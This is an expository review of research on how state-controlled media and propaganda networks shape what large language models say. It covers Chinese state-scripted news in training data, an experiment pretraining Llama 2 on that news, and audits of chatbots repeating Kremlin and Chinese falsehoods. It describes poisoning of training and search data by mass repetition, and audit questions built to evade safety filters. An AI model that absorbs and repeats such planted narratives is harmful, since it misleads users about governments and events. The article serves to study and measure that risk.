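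In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to trace a widely repeated message from training text to chatbots. They concentrated on China, where the ruling party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles traced to such scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They call these articles state-coordinated media and used them in six studies.

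| Study | Comparison | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese web text and state-coordinated articles | 1.64% of web documents overlap substantially | Count |
| 2 | Commercial models' completions of state phrases and other web phrases | 3% to almost 10% of state phrases completed | Indirect evidence of exposure |
| 3 | An open model before and after training on state-scripted news | More favourable to the government almost 80% of the time | Causal, for this model |
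| 4 | The same questions in Chinese and English | Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of human judgments | Causal for language, correlational for state media |
| 5 | The same comparison with real users' questions | Same direction in every model | As in study 4 |
| 6 | 37 countries with more or less press freedom | More favourable answers in the national language where the press is less free | Correlational |

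Study 1 used CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web text that developers can use to train language models. Waight and colleagues compared its 189 million Chinese documents with the state-coordinated articles, counting a match when two texts shared enough five-word sequences. About 3.1 million matched. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the proportion that matched ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so much of this wording had spread elsewhere on the web.

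Documents matching state text outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia 41 to 1. This exaggerates the difference, because it includes copies of state text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of both, the ratio was 12 to 1.

The training text of commercial models is secret, so in study 2 Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and gave the first ten words of each to five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state phrases were probably in the training text, but a model can complete a phrase from memory without endorsing it.

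Study 3 is the only one that changed a model's training text. The researchers continued pretraining copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on state-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, and a third on other Chinese web text. All the copies then received the same English instruction tuning.

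GPT-4o compared answers to 144 questions about China from Llama 2 models trained on extra Chinese text with answers from the original Llama 2. After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. All three kinds of extra text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

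The effect was strongest in Chinese and also appeared in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

Study 4 tested this. For the human judgments, GPT-3.5 answered questions about China in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that nine human assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. When language models were the judges, they rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus.

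Study 5 repeated the comparison with 822 questions from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every commercial model was again more favourable in Chinese.

Study 6 covered 37 countries whose national language is spoken mostly within their borders, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Norway. Four commercial models answered 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English. Answers in the national language favoured the government more in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similarly favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so.

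The pattern also appeared when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, but not when the questions were about the United States or China, so the models were not simply more positive about everything in some languages. The correlation doesn't prove that media control is the cause, because countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much their citizens write online and what those citizens say about their government.

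The main models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 with newer models and found the same patterns. The newer models completed more of the state phrases than the older ones did.

### Repetition, framing and missing opposition

A government that controls the press can publish the same message many times, describe itself favourably in each article, and block critical articles. Any of these could change a model's answers, but only the first is repetition.

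Study 3 partly separates these explanations. The scripted and unscripted articles both came from state-controlled media and covered similar events, so both sets probably contained little criticism, and its absence can't easily explain why the scripted articles had a stronger effect. The scripted articles may have repeated the same phrases more often, or each may have praised the government more. To tell which, the researchers would have had to vary how often a claim appeared while keeping the text equally favourable. They could have tested the effect of missing criticism by adding critical articles in known proportions, as in the controlled experiments with contradictory data.

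The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models either. The state articles came near the end of Llama 2's training, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The comparison also records only which answer is more favourable, so a slight change in tone on most questions could produce a high figure.

An answer can favour a government without being false, depending on which true facts it includes. Whether China is a democracy also depends partly on the definition, unlike the year basketball became an Olympic sport. The six studies therefore show that state media can influence how a model describes a government, but not that repeating a specific false claim makes a model endorse it.

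*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* provides more direct evidence about the effect of text that contradicts a falsehood. It describes a test of four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected a fabrication 93 per cent of the time if at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked it, and 76 per cent of the time if none had. They also used the vocabulary of published corrections that had appeared early enough to be in their training text.

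Fact-checkers may prefer to debunk claims that are easy to disprove, so the comparison could exaggerate the benefit of a fact-check. They may also prefer claims that have spread widely. If so, the most repeated fabrications would be among those that models reject most reliably, and counting a claim's appearances without counting its rebuttals would be misleading.

### Audits that find resistance

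Concern about deliberate flooding of the web grew in March 2025, when Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that a Moscow-based network called Pravda had published more than 3.6 million articles in the previous year. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, said chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers.

Later audits found much lower rates. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims, repeating each question to allow for chance. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported the false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually noting that the claim was disputed or unverified. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard's audit for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters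 and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own audit is also narrow, since it used only 13 questions.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to write questions at scale, basing some on documented Kremlin propaganda and others on ordinary news about Ukraine. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in December. In a summary, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), they report putting 6,000 questions to five leading models and collecting nearly 90,000 answers.

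Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers to questions about the propaganda itself agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When a model presented the Kremlin's perspective, it questioned that perspective more than half the time. The ranking of the models depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with its positions.

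NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. Six popular chatbots, all with web access, answered the 30 questions in English and debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

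One false story blamed Ukraine for damaging a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. The chatbots corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it. They also left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

The rates in these audits are hard to compare because the researchers count different things. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI, for example, failed on a claim about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally. Its answer attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report, and only mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

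In the study of fact-checks, the four models repeated a fabrication in 3 per cent of answers and left it unclear whether the claim was true in another 16 per cent. The failure rate is therefore 3 or 19 per cent, depending on whether unclear answers count as failures.

### What search and later training can hide

These audits can be right even if state media influences models through their training text, because they mostly test whether a chatbot accepts a particular false story, whereas Waight and colleagues asked for open-ended descriptions of governments. A fact-check can settle who shelled a monastery, but no single article can settle how favourably to describe a political system.

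NPR's false stories were also recent. Training text that ended before December 2025 could not have included them, so a model trained on it had to answer from web search or from general knowledge, such as the fact that Kremlin outlets often blame Ukraine for Russian attacks. The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a false story appears thousands of times in pretraining.

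Search helps when reliable pages are easy to find. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when asked about obscure details that major news outlets had not covered, a situation known as a data void. Even 3.6 million articles may be a small share of everything written about the war in Ukraine, but on a subject that nobody else covers, a few articles may be all a search can find. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

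Search can also make chatbots answer questions they would otherwise decline. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), a NewsGuard audit found that refusals fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later, as chatbots began to search the web. False answers rose from 18 to 35 per cent. The drop in refusals explains only part of this rise, because false answers also rose as a share of the questions the chatbots did answer, from about 26 to 35 per cent.

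Later training can hide the effect of frequency in another way. Suppose a pretrained model assigns a probability of 0.70 to 1925, a false date for Olympic basketball, and later training divides the odds of this answer by 20. The probability falls to about 0.10. If the false date had appeared twice as often in pretraining, the probability after later training would be about 0.19. Auditors would not see this difference under greedy decoding, and could easily miss it under random sampling if they asked the question only once or twice.

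Developers' choices can also have the opposite effect. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of their questions. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026), Lin and Blachez of NewsGuard report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. The audit counts a refusal as a failure, but a refusal doesn't mean the model has come to accept a frequently repeated claim.

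How often chatbots repeat falsehoods also depends on the language of the question. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. Asked ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. Stock propaganda phrases, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 18 per cent of the Mandarin answers and 7 per cent of the English ones.

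However, ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English, and the overall difference comes from only ten claims. The subject mattered at least as much as the language. The chatbots repeated 35 per cent of the claims about Taiwan and 20 per cent of those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little local news from Taiwan, which leaves Chinese state media as the main source. NPR and Greene and Shapiro would not have detected this kind of problem by asking English questions about heavily reported events.

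### What an audit cannot show about cause

One falsehood in the Mandarin test was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In English, the chatbot from the French company Mistral said there was no credible evidence of such a petition. In Mandarin, it said the story was true and cited China's state news agency, Xinhua.

The citation suggests that a search result caused the error. But Mistral's model may also have learned from Chinese training text to treat Xinhua as reliable, or its later training may have focused mainly on English questions. Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation sources out of its training data and blocks untrustworthy sites. Outsiders can't check how well either measure works in Mandarin, or tell from the answer alone which cause is responsible.

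Waight and colleagues face the same difficulty with commercial models. Chinese text in general may be more favourable to China than English text, even where the state had no influence on it. In study 3, ordinary Chinese web text also made Llama 2 more favourable to China, though less so than scripted news did. Nobody outside the companies can retrain GPT-4o or Claude without the scripted articles. The researchers therefore base their argument on all six studies together, and acknowledge that the results of each one alone could be explained in other ways.

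When a chatbot rejects a myth, the result is just as hard to interpret, because the rejection may come from its pretraining text, its later training or a fact-check it has just found online. Turning off web search would rule out the last possibility. Testing the model before and after its later training would help to separate the other two, but companies rarely release the earlier version of a commercial model. With open models whose training text is public, researchers could do both and also count how often the myth and its rebuttals appear in that text.
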